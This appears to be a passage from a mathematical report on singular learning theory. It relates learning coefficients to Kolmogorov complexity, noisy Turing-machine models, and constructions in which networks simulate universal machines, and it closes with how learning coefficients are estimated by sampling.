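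For θ = π/4, one fixed program can calculate as many digits as required. Its only input is r, which takes at most about 2 log₂ r bits to encode, so K_r(θ)/r tends to zero. For θ = 1/2, K_r(θ) does not grow with r.

The limit of K_r(θ)/r is called the constructive or effective dimension of θ. If there is no limit, the dimension is the smallest value that the ratio keeps approaching. According to *Fractal Intersections and Products via Algorithmic Dimension* (2016), the original definition used betting strategies on sequences of bits, and the version with Kolmogorov complexity comes from Elvira Mayordomo and Jack Lutz. Since r digits correspond to a tolerance of about 2^(−2r), the minimum learning coefficient is half the dimension whenever the limit exists.

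| Bias θ | Dimension of θ | Minimum coefficient | λ with the uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 or π/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Random digits in every second place, zeros elsewhere | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Almost every θ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The uniform family attains the minimum coefficient for almost every bias but exceeds it for the rest. In the second row, a prior that draws only the random digits and sets the others to zero attains the minimum, with a volume that shrinks as ε^(1/4) (derived here). The same pattern holds for regular families with d parameters. Their λ is always d/2, which is the minimum for almost every parameter setting, so any other computable family that realises the function at such a setting has a coefficient of at least d/2.

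The connection between dimension and volume is already known. *A Note on Pointwise Dimensions* (Neil Lutz, 2016) assigns each region of space the size 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that outputs a rational point in that region. Lutz observes that the dimension of x is the exponent at which the size of a ball around x shrinks with its radius. λ is the same kind of exponent, but with size measured by the prior instead of 2^(−K).

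The ratio K_r(θ)/r need not converge as r grows. *Algorithmic information, plane Kakeya sets, and conditional dimension* (2015) cites a theorem that for any α ≤ β between 0 and 1, there are numbers θ for which the ratio has lower limit α and upper limit β. If α < β, K(θ; ε) does not grow at a fixed rate, so no single number describes how complex the coin is at small tolerances.

The definition in *Extending the Reach of the Point-to-Set Principle* begins by assigning a point of the space to each string of bits, and this assignment can affect the dimension even though the choice of machine does not. For example, if the assignment maps the string 0 to a particular bias with random digits, that bias has dimension zero relative to that assignment (derived here). Two assignments give the same dimensions if programs can translate accurately between them, but they may give different dimensions if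 no program can. Kolmogorov complexity has the same encoding problem, but it is weaker here because any computable encoding of functions will do.

### Bits needed to refine a parameter

Murfet's reading of λ as the cost of refining a parameter leads to a similar inequality. Let w₀ have a divergence below ε, and suppose we want a parameter with a divergence below a smaller tolerance η. At about λ bits for each halving of the tolerance (ignoring the multiplicity), this suggests that

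K(refined parameter | w₀) ≤ λ log₂(ε/η).

Here K(x | y) is the number of bits needed to specify x given y, in the notation of *Algorithmic Fractal Dimensions in Geometric Measure Theory* (2020). With a local learning coefficient of 100, reducing a parameter's divergence from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁸ takes about 2,000 bits. Murfet said this was the only relation he knew of between a network parameter's learning coefficient and its Kolmogorov complexity.

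He only suggested this, but the list used above proves it for Gaussian noise and the global coefficient (derived here). We build the list at tolerance η and admit only functions within 2√ε of the one that w₀ computes. Their regions do not overlap and all lie within 4√ε of f, so the list has at most about V_A(f, 16ε)/V_A(f, η) entries, which is a constant times (ε/η)^λ. Specifying a position on this list takes λ log₂(ε/η) bits, up to a constant and terms of order log log(1/η). The resulting parameter has a divergence below 36η instead of η, which again changes only the constant.

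If we hold ε fixed and add the bits for w₀, K(f; η) cannot grow faster than λ log₂(1/η), where λ is again the minimum learning coefficient. The reverse inequality is false. For a fair coin in the uniform family, λ log₂(ε/η) rises by half a bit each time η halves, but a program that prints 1/2 without using w₀ stays the same length.

If the minimum description is long, the volume of parameters within the error tolerance must be small in every computable family, but a short program guarantees a large volume only in U. For the volume to be large in an ordinary architecture too, the parameters would have to store and run the program without reducing the volume much more than the program's length requires. Bushnaq's second conjecture is that this holds for a suitable class of networks.

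## Learning coefficients of Turing machine codes

*Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) builds a statistical model whose parameters are noisy Turing machine programs. It bounds the model's learning coefficient λ by the size of the smallest program that solves the problem.

A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, and is always in one of finitely many states. Its program is a table with one row for each pair of a symbol and a state. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026) analyses the machine below in detail. The machine decides whether a string of A's and B's contains an A, starting on the first letter in the state "reject". Each of the six instructions below is one row of its program, and every row also writes back the symbol just read.

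| Symbol read | If the state is "reject" | If the state is "accept" |
|---|---|---|
| blank | keep the state, don't move | keep the state, don't move |
| A | switch to "accept", don't move | keep the state, don't move |
| B | keep the state, move right | keep the state, don't move |

Clift and colleagues replace each of the three instructions in every row of the table with a probability distribution over the possible instructions. With N symbols and M states, a row has N − 1 free parameters for the symbol to write, M − 1 for the next state and 2 for the move, for a total of M + N. The table has MN rows, so the model has d = MN(M + N) parameters. For the machine above, d is 30.

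A universal machine runs the noisy table for a fixed number of steps t, drawing a new sample each time it reads an instruction. The model's prediction is the distribution of the final state. Ordinary programs are the corners of this parameter space, where every distribution puts all its weight on one instruction. The probability of each final state is a polynomial in the parameters, so it is analytic, as singular learning theory requires.

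### The bound and its proof

Let q be a problem, meaning a distribution of input strings together with the right final state for each. Let c(q) be the smallest value of M′N′ for which some machine with M′ states and N′ symbols solves the problem. Theorem 4.1 of *Geometry of Program Synthesis* states that

λ ≤ ½(M + N) c(q).

The proof starts from a smallest solution and fixes its M′N′ rows. If these rows are exactly right, the machine never reaches any other row, so the other rows can contain anything. The solution set therefore includes a piece on which only M′N′(M + N) parameters are fixed, and each fixed parameter contributes at most ½ to λ.

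Suppose the table has room for ten states and ten symbols, but two states and three symbols are enough for the problem. The upper bound d/2 is 1,000, while the theorem gives a bound of 60. If the smallest solution needs every available state and symbol, the theorem does not improve on d/2.

When the task is to print a given string on an empty tape and the machine has enough steps, Clift and colleagues equate c(q) with the string's Kolmogorov complexity, up to a constant factor.

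### The detectA experiment

Clift and colleagues call the problem of finding an A in a string detectA. They gave the machine ten steps and strings of at least four letters, with a maximum length between seven and ten. For this problem, the theorem gives no bound lower than the ceiling of 15 (derived here). An A may come after the fourth letter, so the machine has to keep looking, and on the string BBBB it reads a blank. It therefore needs both states and all three symbols.

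Counting free parameters directly gives a tighter bound. Clift and colleagues describe a noisy solution with 14 parameters that can vary without affecting the answer, which leaves 16 fixed and gives λ ≤ 8. Another solution set, derived here, has 20 free parameters. All three "accept" rows must keep the machine in "accept", and the "reject" row for A must switch it to "accept". The "reject" rows for B and blank must keep the machine in "reject" and move right. These requirements set ten probabilities to zero. Each adds ½ to the bound, so λ ≤ 5.

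The sampled estimates were roughly in this range. At two sampling temperatures, they were 8.1 and 6.5 for strings of up to seven letters, and 3.2 and 3.4 for strings of up to ten letters. The standard deviations were between 1.0 and 3.5, and Clift and colleagues present the results as rough estimates from short runs.

A second problem, parityCheck, is to decide whether a string has as many A's as B's. Its table has 24 rows and 240 parameters, yet the estimates were between 3.9 and 4.4, about the same as for detectA. But with only 100 training examples, the sampler used a loose tolerance, so the estimates may be weak evidence about the exponent as ε → 0.

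### Solutions on the boundary

Counting ½ for each fixed parameter assumes that D grows quadratically around a solution. On the boundary of the parameter space, D can grow linearly, and a single parameter can then contribute 1 to the learning coefficient, as with the coin that never shows tails. Clift and colleagues prove that for a deterministic problem with finitely many inputs, every solution is on the boundary, because being right with certainty requires some probabilities to be exactly zero. Their proof of Theorem 4.1 cites a theorem of Watanabe's for the factor ½ without discussing the boundary.

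In this model, D is the average of −log(probability of the right final state), which is approximately the probability of an error. That probability is linear in the small probabilities of wrong instructions, so a fixed parameter can add 1 to the learning coefficient instead of ½.

The theorem as stated is false for some problems (derived here). Suppose the table has three symbols and 20 states. The input is a single letter, A or B with equal probability, and after one step the machine must still be in its starting state. A machine with one state and two symbols solves this, so c(q) = 2 and the theorem gives λ ≤ 23. Counting the blank as a third symbol raises the bound only to 34.5. But the rows for reading A and B in the starting state each have 19 wrong next states, and D is about half the sum of these 38 probabilities. With the uniform prior, the volume of the region where D < ε shrinks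 as ε^38, so λ = 38.

Dropping the ½ repairs the theorem. The polynomial for the error probability has bounded slope, so D < ε whenever every fixed parameter is within a constant times ε of its target. This gives λ ≤ (M + N)c(q), which is also derived here. The two solution sets for detectA then give bounds of 16 and 10, and all the estimates are below both bounds.

Murfet and Troiani keep the ½ by changing the model. They mix both the true answers and the model's predictions with a small fraction μ of random guessing, so no answer has probability zero. They credit Tom Waring with the idea of smoothing both. His master's thesis, *Geometric perspectives on program synthesis and semantics*, is listed on Murfet's website, The Rising Sea, under October 2021. After this smoothing, D lies between constant multiples of the mean squared error probability. D is then quadratic in the fixed parameters,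 and the proof of Theorem 4.1 works as written.

Smoothing exactly halves λ for any problem with finitely many inputs (derived here). The mean of the squared error probabilities is at least the square of their mean and at most a constant multiple of that square. The new D is therefore within constant factors of the square of the old D, which halves the exponent λ. In the one-step example, λ falls from 38 to 19.

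The size of μ does not affect λ, but it determines when the new value becomes relevant. If the error probability e is much larger than μ, D is still about e, and D becomes e²/μ only when e is much smaller than μ. With μ = 10⁻⁹, a learner would need about a billion examples before its complexity penalty began to grow at the lower rate. All the coefficients below are for the smoothed model.

### Two machines for one function

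Murfet and Troiani argue that two programs can compute the same function and still have different local learning coefficients, so that a Bayesian learner with enough data prefers one to the other. They compare the machine above with a second detectA machine that moves left after finding an A. Both machines have coefficient ½ in the one parameter that Murfet and Troiani vary for both.

A smaller example, derived here, does show a difference. A machine with two states, "start" and "finish", runs for three steps on a tape whose only symbol is the blank, and it must end in "finish". One program moves to "finish" and stays there. The other moves to "finish", back to "start", and then to "finish" again. Both programs have two rows and use both.

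In the first program, let u be the probability that the "start" row wrongly keeps the machine in "start", and v the probability that the "finish" row wrongly sends it back. If the machine fails to leave "start", it tries again at the next step, so this mistake causes a wrong result only if it happens three times in a row. The machine also recovers from a wrong return to "start" unless it happens at the last step. The error probability is therefore about v + u³, and λ = ½(1 + 1/3) = 2/3.

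In the alternating program, a single mistake at any step leaves the machine in the wrong state at the end. The error probability is linear in both parameters, so λ = 1.

With uniform priors, the settings around the first program that fail less than once in a thousand runs have about 290 times the volume of those around the second. The learner's preference for the first program grows roughly as n^(1/3), where n is the number of examples.

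With t steps instead of three, the coefficient of the first program is ½ + 1/(2t). The "start" row is necessary and the machine reads it on every run, but its contribution to λ goes to zero as t grows. For odd t, the alternating program still works and its coefficient is still 1. So λ does not measure the length of a program, or even the number of rows it uses.

Murfet and Troiani also calculate the curvature of D around their detectA machine, running it for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters. They find that only four of the 30 directions have any curvature. At an interior point this would guarantee only λ ≥ 2, but detectA is on the boundary, which allows the stronger bound derived here. Six wrong instructions can each cause an error alone, and the error probability is at least a constant times the sum of their probabilities. Probabilities cannot be negative, so this sum is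 small only if all six are small, which gives a local coefficient of at least 3. Setting those six probabilities and two more to zero removes every error, so the coefficient is at most 4.

### Error correction

The first of the two small programs has a lower coefficient because it recovers from mistakes. Murfet and Troiani prove a general bound for this effect. They choose a set of d_J wrong instructions that may occur and assume that all other instructions are always read correctly. If the program still gives the right answer whenever at most C of the allowed mistakes happen during a run, then

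λ_J ≤ d_J / (2(C + 1)),

where λ_J is the local coefficient with only those d_J parameters free to vary.

A wrong answer requires at least C + 1 mistakes, so the error probability has no terms below degree C + 1, and its square has none below degree 2(C + 1). D therefore stays below ε as long as each parameter is at most a constant times ε^(1/(2(C + 1))). Multiplying these ranges together gives the bound on the learning coefficient. Each parameter contributes at most the usual ½ when C = 0 and at most ¼ when C = 1.

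A program needs fewer bits for a single instruction if it reads the instruction three times and follows the majority (derived here). If each reading is wrong with probability w, the majority is wrong with probability about 3w². Keeping this below 0.001 requires w below about 0.018, which takes 5.8 bits under a uniform prior, whereas a single reading requires w below 0.001, which takes 10 bits.

The theorem has to be restricted to a chosen set of mistakes because nothing can correct an error in the last instruction that writes the final state. In the detectA machine, 24 of the 30 possible wrong instructions never cause an error alone, so the theorem gives a bound of 24/4 = 6 when only those can occur. This bound is loose, because only two of the 24 have to be rare to prevent all errors, which gives a coefficient of at most 1 (derived in this report).

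Adding error correction to a program usually takes extra rows, for example to count votes, and these rows add parameters. Murfet and Troiani therefore don't claim that error correction always lowers the coefficient in the full model. The program that moves to "finish" and stays there needs no extra rows, and its coefficient is lower even with every parameter free.

### How much depends on the universal machine

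Theorem 4.1 bounds λ from above in terms of program length, but a factor bound would also need a lower bound, which the theorem does not provide. The factor ½(M + N) also grows with the size of the table, even when the function and its shortest program stay the same.

This growth is not just a weakness of the proof, because λ is exactly M − 1 in the one-step example with M states available (derived here). Allowing 1,024 states instead of 20 raises λ from 19 to 1,023, although the machine still only has to stay in its starting state. Every wrong next state in each row must have low probability, and each one adds ½ to λ under the uniform prior.

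λ is much smaller if the universal machine reads each instruction in the table as a binary number, with a separate error probability for each bit (derived here). Naming one of 1,024 states then takes ten parameters instead of 1,023. The two relevant rows together have 20 bits that must be right, so λ = 10. In general, λ is at most half the number of bits in the rows the program uses, which is much closer to a bound by program length.

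The two models run the same Turing machines and solve the same problems, but for this problem λ is M − 1 in one and log₂ M in the other. Since M can be any power of two, no constant bounds the difference or the ratio between these values.

Error correction can also be built into the universal machine (derived here). Suppose that each time it needs a bit, the machine reads it 2C + 1 times and takes the majority. The programs are unchanged, so every string keeps the same Kolmogorov complexity. A bit that was wrong with probability w is now wrong with a probability proportional to w^(C+1) for small w. For any deterministic problem with finitely many inputs, the error probability near a solution is comparable to a sum of products of small bit-error probabilities. Raising each bit-error probability to the power C + 1 divides every learning coefficient by C + 1.

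For fixed C, the learning coefficients for the two universal machines therefore differ by at most a constant factor, but no constant bounds their difference, because λ can be arbitrarily large. Since C can be any whole number, no single factor works for all universal machines. Repeated reading plays the same role here as the odd power q in the power-family example.

Clift and colleagues suggest using this freedom to give the universal machine built-in subroutines that change the singularities and make learning easier. Murfet and Troiani describe an extreme case in which the universal machine recognises part of a program and looks up the result instead of running it, so the structure of that part has no effect on the geometry. They consider whether some features of the geometry might be independent of the universal machine, as Kolmogorov complexity is to some degree, but conclude that "it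 is unclear what statement one could even hope for".

Their own machine is not fully universal, because it can simulate only programs that fit the chosen numbers of states and symbols. A large enough table can hold any finite collection of programs, but a theorem covering programs of every length would need tables of unlimited size. With the original encoding, λ can grow along with the table. With binary instructions, the contribution to λ from naming a state grows only as log₂ M, as does the length of an ordinary program whose instructions must name one of M states.

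## Running a universal machine inside a transformer or recurrent network

Clift, Murfet and Troiani fix the universal machine in advance, so their models learn only its program. An ordinary network has no machine built in, so Bushnaq proposes in *Proof idea* to use some of the weights to simulate a universal machine and others to hold its program. The hope is that the network then needs only a fixed number of bits more than the length of the program.

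### Bushnaq's plan

The plan is to reproduce a property of machines with a uniform prior over programs, which is that functions with short programs are more likely even though all strings are equally likely. If a 1,000-bit program computes f, then so does every 10,000-bit string that begins with that program, because the machine stops reading where the program ends. At least 2^9000 of the 2^10000 strings therefore compute f, so a random string computes f with probability at least 2^(−1000).

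Bushnaq wants the same to happen with a uniform prior over weights:

1. Limit the machine's running time and memory, so that a finite network can simulate it.
2. Run the network in a loop. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, passes a row of tokens through a stack of blocks, and its output can go back in as input for the next pass. A recurrent network loops by design.
3. Set the weights in a few blocks so that they simulate the machine.
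4. Use the weights in the other blocks to store the program and feed it to the machine.
5. A shorter program leaves more of the storage unused. If unused weights can take any value, functions with shorter programs take up more of the parameter space.

In September 2025, Bushnaq turned the plan into two conjectures in *From SLT to AIT*. Both bound a Bayesian learner's total log loss, with an allowance for the tolerance ε. Let M be the bounded machine and A the network architecture.

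- **Conjecture 1 (the machine simulates the network).** For any function g that A computes, a learner using M has at most g's loss, plus the cost Ŝ_A(g, ε), plus the length of a description of A on M.
- **Conjecture 2 (the network simulates the machine).** For any program p on M, a learner using A has at most p's loss, plus the length of p, plus the length of a description of M in A.

He expects something like the first to be true, because a machine with enough time can simulate any network to any chosen floating-point precision. He expects the second to fail for architectures that cannot run programs, such as families of polynomials. At first he thought being able to simulate a bounded machine would be enough. Transformers run in a loop can do this, but the proof for them was harder than he expected, and he now leaves open whether the architecture needs some further property.

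### A machine can simulate a network

Conjecture 1 holds, with 2ε in place of ε, if the network's log-probabilities do not change abruptly with its weights and the weights have a uniform prior over a cube (derived here). Let the program begin with an interpreter i_A that contains a description of the architecture. The interpreter reads the next dj bits as the first j binary digits of each of the d weights, then runs the network with those weights.

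A random string begins with i_A with probability 2^(−|i_A|). The digits after it are also random, so they give the same distribution as drawing the weights from the uniform prior and rounding them. If j is large enough, rounding changes no log-probability by more than ε, so any setting within ε of g is still within 2ε after rounding. Writing Ŝ_M for the cost under random programs,

Ŝ_M(g, 2ε) ≤ Ŝ_A(g, ε) + |i_A|.

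The number of digits does not appear in this bound. A billion weights with 16 digits each take up 16 billion bits of the string, but they affect the bound only through the share of settings that come close to g. The machine still needs enough time and memory to run the network, and the strings must be long enough to hold all the digits.

In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) prove a related theorem for Solomonoff induction without limits on time or memory. Their machine draws more digits of the weights as it produces data, instead of using a precision chosen in advance, so that at step t the rounding changes the log-probability of the next data point by at most 1/t². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so the total error never exceeds 1.65 nats, or 2.4 bits, however long the data set is.

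A universal machine can run this sampler after reading a fixed prefix, so Solomonoff induction's negative log-probability for any data is at most the network's free energy plus a constant. For independent data from a true distribution that meets Watanabe's conditions, the complexity penalty in this bound is again λ log n to leading order, and the description of the architecture affects only the bounded term. The theorem requires that the data be strings of a fixed length and that every such string have at least some fixed positive probability at every parameter.

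This bound can be loose. If a k-bit program computes w₀ exactly, Solomonoff induction also satisfies a bound of n L_n(w₀) plus about k bits, with no log n term (derived here).

### What it costs to store a program

The second conjecture is harder because of the storage. In a comment under *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq describes a store with one ReLU unit for each program bit. When the program is short, a very negative bias can switch off each unit it doesn't need. The unit's other weights can then vary, but only while they are too small to overcome the bias. He says this is not enough freedom. For the program's length to enter the bound without a factor above 1, the unneeded weights and biases would have to be free to take any value.

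The number of bits needed to switch off a unit depends on the prior (derived here). Suppose the unit has 512 incoming weights, each with a uniform prior between −1 and 1, and its inputs lie in the same range. If the bias has the same prior, the probability that the unit is off for every possible input is only about 2^(−3885). If the bias can range from −1,000 to 1,000, the probability is 0.37, so switching the unit off takes 1.4 bits.

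The units in use matter too. If each of them costs s bits and each unused one costs u bits, a store of L units with a program of length |p| costs

L u + (s − u)|p|.

The first term is the same for all programs. The factor on |p| is s − u, which is large if a unit has to fix hundreds of weights to hold one bit.

Bushnaq gave a figure for this factor in a comment under *Proof idea*. Let each weight have b bits, and let r be the width of the residual stream, the list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token. Apart from a bounded term, his bound on the learner's excess loss when the program generates the data is

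b × [number of weights in the simulator + (9/2 + 5r/2)|p|] bits.

With 16-bit weights, a residual stream of width 512 and a 1,000-bit program, the second term is about 20.6 million bits, or more than 20,000 bits for each bit of program. Bushnaq called his way of storing the program "stupidly inefficient" and thought a better one might reduce the factor (9/2 + 5r/2) to 1, but he had no proof. The bound comes from an unpublished sketch, and he has since warned that the February post contains many mistakes.

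Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, store the program outside the blocks, in extra tokens placed before the input. The embeddings of these tokens are learned in training, and the blocks act as the interpreter. Every layer uses the same weights, so the interpreter's weight count does not grow with the running time. Tokens after the end of the program don't affect the output or add to the description length.

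With this design, the number of bits needed to describe the weights is the program's length plus a constant. Shaw and colleagues use a mixture of Gaussian distributions that adapts to the weights, rather than a uniform prior, so weights that cluster around a few values take few bits to describe. If the program is stored in the blocks' own weights instead, their bound grows with the square of the program's length, because both dimensions of the weight matrices have to grow with that length.

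They also tested whether training finds a solution with such a short description. The task was parity, deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. With weights compiled by hand from a program, the description took 870 bits and the transformer got every longer test string right. Training from a random start with the same objective did not find this solution. The trained network fitted the training data perfectly, but its description took 2.8 million bits and its accuracy on longer strings was 60.4%. A bound on volume concerns an ideal Bayesian learner and does not rule out such failures by the optimiser.

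### Storing a program with a uniform prior

A network can also store programs at almost exactly one bit per program bit under a uniform prior (derived here). One small ReLU network, with the same weights for every cell and step, can update each cell in a row from its own values and those of its two neighbours. Such a row can simulate a universal Turing machine, because the machine changes its tape only at the head and a ReLU network can compute any rule on zeros and ones.

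We can make the starting values of the program cells learnable, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. Before the machine starts, each of these cells repeatedly replaces its value x with 2x − ½, cut off at 0 and 1. Each repetition doubles the distance from ½, so after m repetitions every cell holds exactly 0 or 1 unless it started within 2^(−m−1) of ½.

A cell therefore ends up with the desired bit with probability ½(1 − 2^(−m)). For m = 20, specifying a 1,000-bit program takes 1,000.001 bits. Cells the machine never reads add no bits, because they can start anywhere, including close to ½. Bushnaq's ReLU store did not give unread cells this freedom.

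The shared weights must still be accurate, which takes I(ε) bits. This number depends on the tolerance and the design of the network but not on the program, because the update rule can push each cell back towards 0 or 1 at every step, which keeps small errors from building up. The total is at most |p| + I(ε) + 1 bits if 2^m is at least twice the number of bits read. So Conjecture 2 holds for this architecture if the inputs are strings of bounded length and I(ε) counts as the description length of M.

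The cells can also hold an interpreter for another architecture A, followed by the digits of A's weights. Combined with the argument for Conjecture 1, this gives, for a large enough cell network B,

Ŝ_B(g, 3ε) ≤ Ŝ_A(g, ε) + |i_A| + I(ε) + 1.

For example, suppose B has 10,000 shared weights and each needs 20 bits. Then I(ε) is 200,000 bits for every architecture A and every function g. If the networks A₁, A₂, … differ only in size, |i_A| grows only by the bits needed to state the size. At a fixed tolerance, B is therefore as good as any of them up to an additive term that does not depend on the function.

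This is still not a two-sided theorem for networks of equal size. B must have room for all the digits of A's weights, so it has to be larger than A, and two networks cannot each be larger than the other. The result also does not constrain λ in a fixed B, because the number of digits grows without limit as ε goes to zero and eventually exceeds the number of cells. A row of cells with one shared rule is also an unusual architecture, and the proof does not apply to a transformer that stores its program in ordinary weight matrices.

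### Does program length affect λ?

Murfet objected to Bushnaq's plan by pointing out that, in a continuous family, a prior based on program length affects only the constant term and not λ. He argued that any link between λ and program length would have to arise in some other way.

Bushnaq replied under *Proof idea* that the architecture itself gives short programs more volume under a uniform prior over the weights, so the prior doesn't need to include program length. He added that his bound multiplies the program's length by the number of bits per weight, b, so this term grows as the weights become more precise. With real-valued weights and n data points, he expected ½ log n to replace b.

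If that is right, his construction gives an upper bound on λ of half the expression in square brackets (derived here). In the example with a 1,000-bit program, the storage adds 642,250 to this bound. The true λ may be lower because, as Bushnaq noted, the network might have a simpler way to make the same predictions than simulating a machine.

λ need not grow with the length of the program, because the digits of a single real-valued weight can hold a program of any length. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (Young and Witbrock, 2024) cites a 1992 construction by Siegelmann and Sontag in which a recurrent network with 1,058 neurons emulates a universal machine. The paper also describes how the digits of one neuron's value can serve as the machine's memory. If every neuron is connected to every other, the network has about 1.1 million weights. λ is then at most half that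 number, or about 560,000, even for a program of a billion bits, provided the program is stored in the digits of a learnable starting value (derived here).

The program's length still adds to the constant term, but not to λ. The digits take up a share of the prior that shrinks exponentially with the program's length but does not depend on ε. The network can read a digit by multiplying the stored number by a constant and removing the leading digit, which magnifies any error in the weights that do the reading. Longer programs therefore need these weights to be more precise, which also adds only to the constant term. In practice, weights have limited precision, so a 16-bit weight can hold at most 16 bits of program.

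The row of cells shows the same split without requiring extreme precision (derived here). Suppose that it predicts the machine's output bit with Gaussian noise, and that d_I shared weights do the simulating. For a program that computes f exactly,

S_B(f, ε) ≤ |p| + ½ d_I log₂(1/ε) + C,

where C does not depend on the program. So λ is at most d_I/2, and the program's length is in the constant term, as Murfet said. But nobody put it there by choosing a special prior, so Bushnaq is right about that.

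The constant term can also be larger than the log n term. With 10,000 shared weights, a million-bit program and a million data points, the log n term in this bound is about 100,000 bits, while the program takes a million. The two become equal only at n = 2^200. Two functions could therefore have the same bound on λ but require very different numbers of bits for any data set anyone could collect.

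### Weight norm and program length

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves a two-sided result for a different quantity. The network is a transformer that applies one block repeatedly and adds a token at every step so that its memory can keep growing. Each weight is a multiple of a fixed number δ and cannot exceed a fixed size. When all weights are 0 or ±δ, Musat's measure of the network's size is the number of non-zero weights.

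Let N(f) be the smallest such size among networks that compute f. Then, as K(f) goes to infinity,

N(f) / [K(f)/log₂ K(f)] → 1.

The logarithm appears because a non-zero weight carries information through its position. In a matrix with a million entries, stating which one is non-zero takes 20 bits. Musat proves the lower bound on N(f) by listing the positions and values of a network's non-zero weights, which gives a program for f. He proves the upper bound by storing the program in the pattern of non-zero weights in a matrix and having the rest of the network run it. The choice of universal machine makes no difference in the limit.

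But a program of a million bits is still far from the limit. K/log₂ K is about 50,000, while Musat's formula gives about 375,000 non-zero weights in the storage matrix, more than seven times as many (calculated for this report).

The theorem concerns the smallest network that computes f, but a Bayesian learner responds to the total volume of all networks that compute f. Musat asks whether a prior that favours small weights also favours short programs, and finds an obstacle when every weight is drawn independently from the same distribution and the network gets ever larger. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the probability of drawing a network with a small norm goes to zero. If that number stays bounded, almost no network ever outputs anything.

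He leaves open whether the first kind of prior could still give a sensible distribution over programs. The row of cells avoids the problem because only its store grows, and the simulator's number of weights stays fixed. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) argues that frontier AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction, but it also leaves open whether an architecture is biased this way before training.

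### Program length and circuit size

All these constructions rely on loops, which feedforward networks don't have. Bushnaq therefore suggested that λ follows circuit size in feedforward networks and program length only in recurrent ones.

A function that a short program computes can require a very large circuit, as Kaarel Hänni also pointed out in a comment under *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, his published discussion with Bushnaq and Dmitry Vaintrob. A counting argument gives an extreme example (derived here). There are 2^(2^100) functions from 100 bits to one bit, which is more than the number of circuits with 4 × 10²⁷ gates, so circuits of this size can't compute them all. A short program can go through the functions in order and pick the first one that no such circuit computes.

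That program would run for a very long time, but Bushnaq's machine has a time limit. A program that runs for T steps with s cells of memory can be unrolled into a circuit with about T × s copies of the machine's rule. The gap between circuit size and program length therefore depends on the running time and memory the machine allows.

Musat cites a result by Jacot (2025) that supports the same division for weight norms. In residual networks without loops, the size of the smallest binary circuit that approximates a function gives upper and lower bounds on the smallest weight norm. But these results are about norms and do not show that λ follows circuit size.

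For λ itself, there is a provable gap between a recurrent network and a feedforward network with one hidden layer (derived here). The tent map

t(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − ½)

rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on the second half. Let f_T be the result of applying it T times. It zigzags up and down and has 2^T − 1 kinks.

A recurrent network can compute f_T with two ReLU units and seven parameters, which it reuses at each step, so its λ is at most 3.5 for every T. In a network with one hidden layer, each kink in f_T needs its own unit. The kink's position and change of slope must both be right to within about √ε, so each kink adds 1 to λ, and λ is at least 2^T − 1 even if the network has extra units.

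| Steps T | Recurrent network | Feedforward, T hidden layers | Feedforward, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | λ ≤ 3.5 | λ ≤ 17.5 | λ ≥ 31 |
| 10 | λ ≤ 3.5 | λ ≤ 35 | λ ≥ 1,023 |
| 20 | λ ≤ 3.5 | λ ≤ 70 | λ ≥ 1,048,575 |

So neither an additive bound nor a factor bound holds between recurrent networks and networks with one hidden layer, even if both compute f_T exactly. The values in the middle column come from giving each of the T steps its own seven parameters. They are only upper bounds, so they do not show that λ has to grow with T in deep feedforward networks. Proving Bushnaq's suggestion for these networks would require a lower bound that covers every way of computing f_T at any depth, including ways that pack many bits into a few precise weights.

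## Testing for a bound with measured learning coefficients

For networks without a proof, such as deep feedforward networks, one could estimate λ for the same functions in two architectures and compare the values. One reason to try is that Lau and colleagues think λ may be independent of the model for neural networks, or for some broad class of them, because a network's weights seem more like source code than like tuning constants. They stress, however, that λ measures complexity for one particular model. A class in which λ agrees up to a constant or a factor cannot contain both tanh and ReLU networks, so measurements are most useful for pairs of architectures that the proofs do not cover.

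### How the estimator works

The method starts from a trained parameter w\* and draws other parameters w near it, with probability density proportional to

exp(−t L_n(w) − ½γ|w − w\*|²), where t = n/log n.

L_n(w) is the average loss on n data points. The first term favours parameters with low loss, but less strongly than the Bayesian posterior, which has n in place of t. Statisticians call this a tempered posterior. The second term keeps the samples close to w\*, and γ sets the strength of this pull. The estimate is

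λ̂(w\*) = t × [average of L_n(w) over the samples − L_n(w\*)].

A short calculation, derived here, shows why this gives λ. It assumes m = 1, replaces the random loss with its average, and leaves out the pull. If the volume of parameters near w\* with excess loss below ε is proportional to ε^λ, then the excess loss of a sampled parameter has density proportional to ε^(λ−1) e^(−tε). This distribution has mean λ/t, and multiplying by t gives λ. With a million data points, t is about 72,000, so λ = 100 corresponds to an average excess loss of 0.0014.

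Lau and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the parameters downhill on a small batch of data, pulls them back towards w\* and adds Gaussian noise. If the steps are too small or too few, the sampler does not spread far enough and the estimate is too low. If the steps are too large, the estimate is too high or the run diverges.

A theorem of Watanabe's, restated in *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025), shows that exact sampling gives the right value on average as n grows, provided that no equally good parameter nearby has a lower local coefficient. But no theorem guarantees that SGLD samples a neural network's parameters correctly. The existing proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows, and the loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, which breaks that limit for every N above 1.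 We can therefore only find out how accurate the estimates are by comparing them with known values.

### Accuracy where the answer is known

Lau and colleagues (AISTATS 2025) made this comparison on about 550 random deep linear networks, for which Aoyagi's formula gives the exact coefficient. The networks had up to 40 hidden layers and between about a thousand and 100 million parameters. The estimates followed the exact values closely over the whole range, both at parameter values known to be correct and at those found by training. The paper plots the errors but doesn't give a single number summarizing them.

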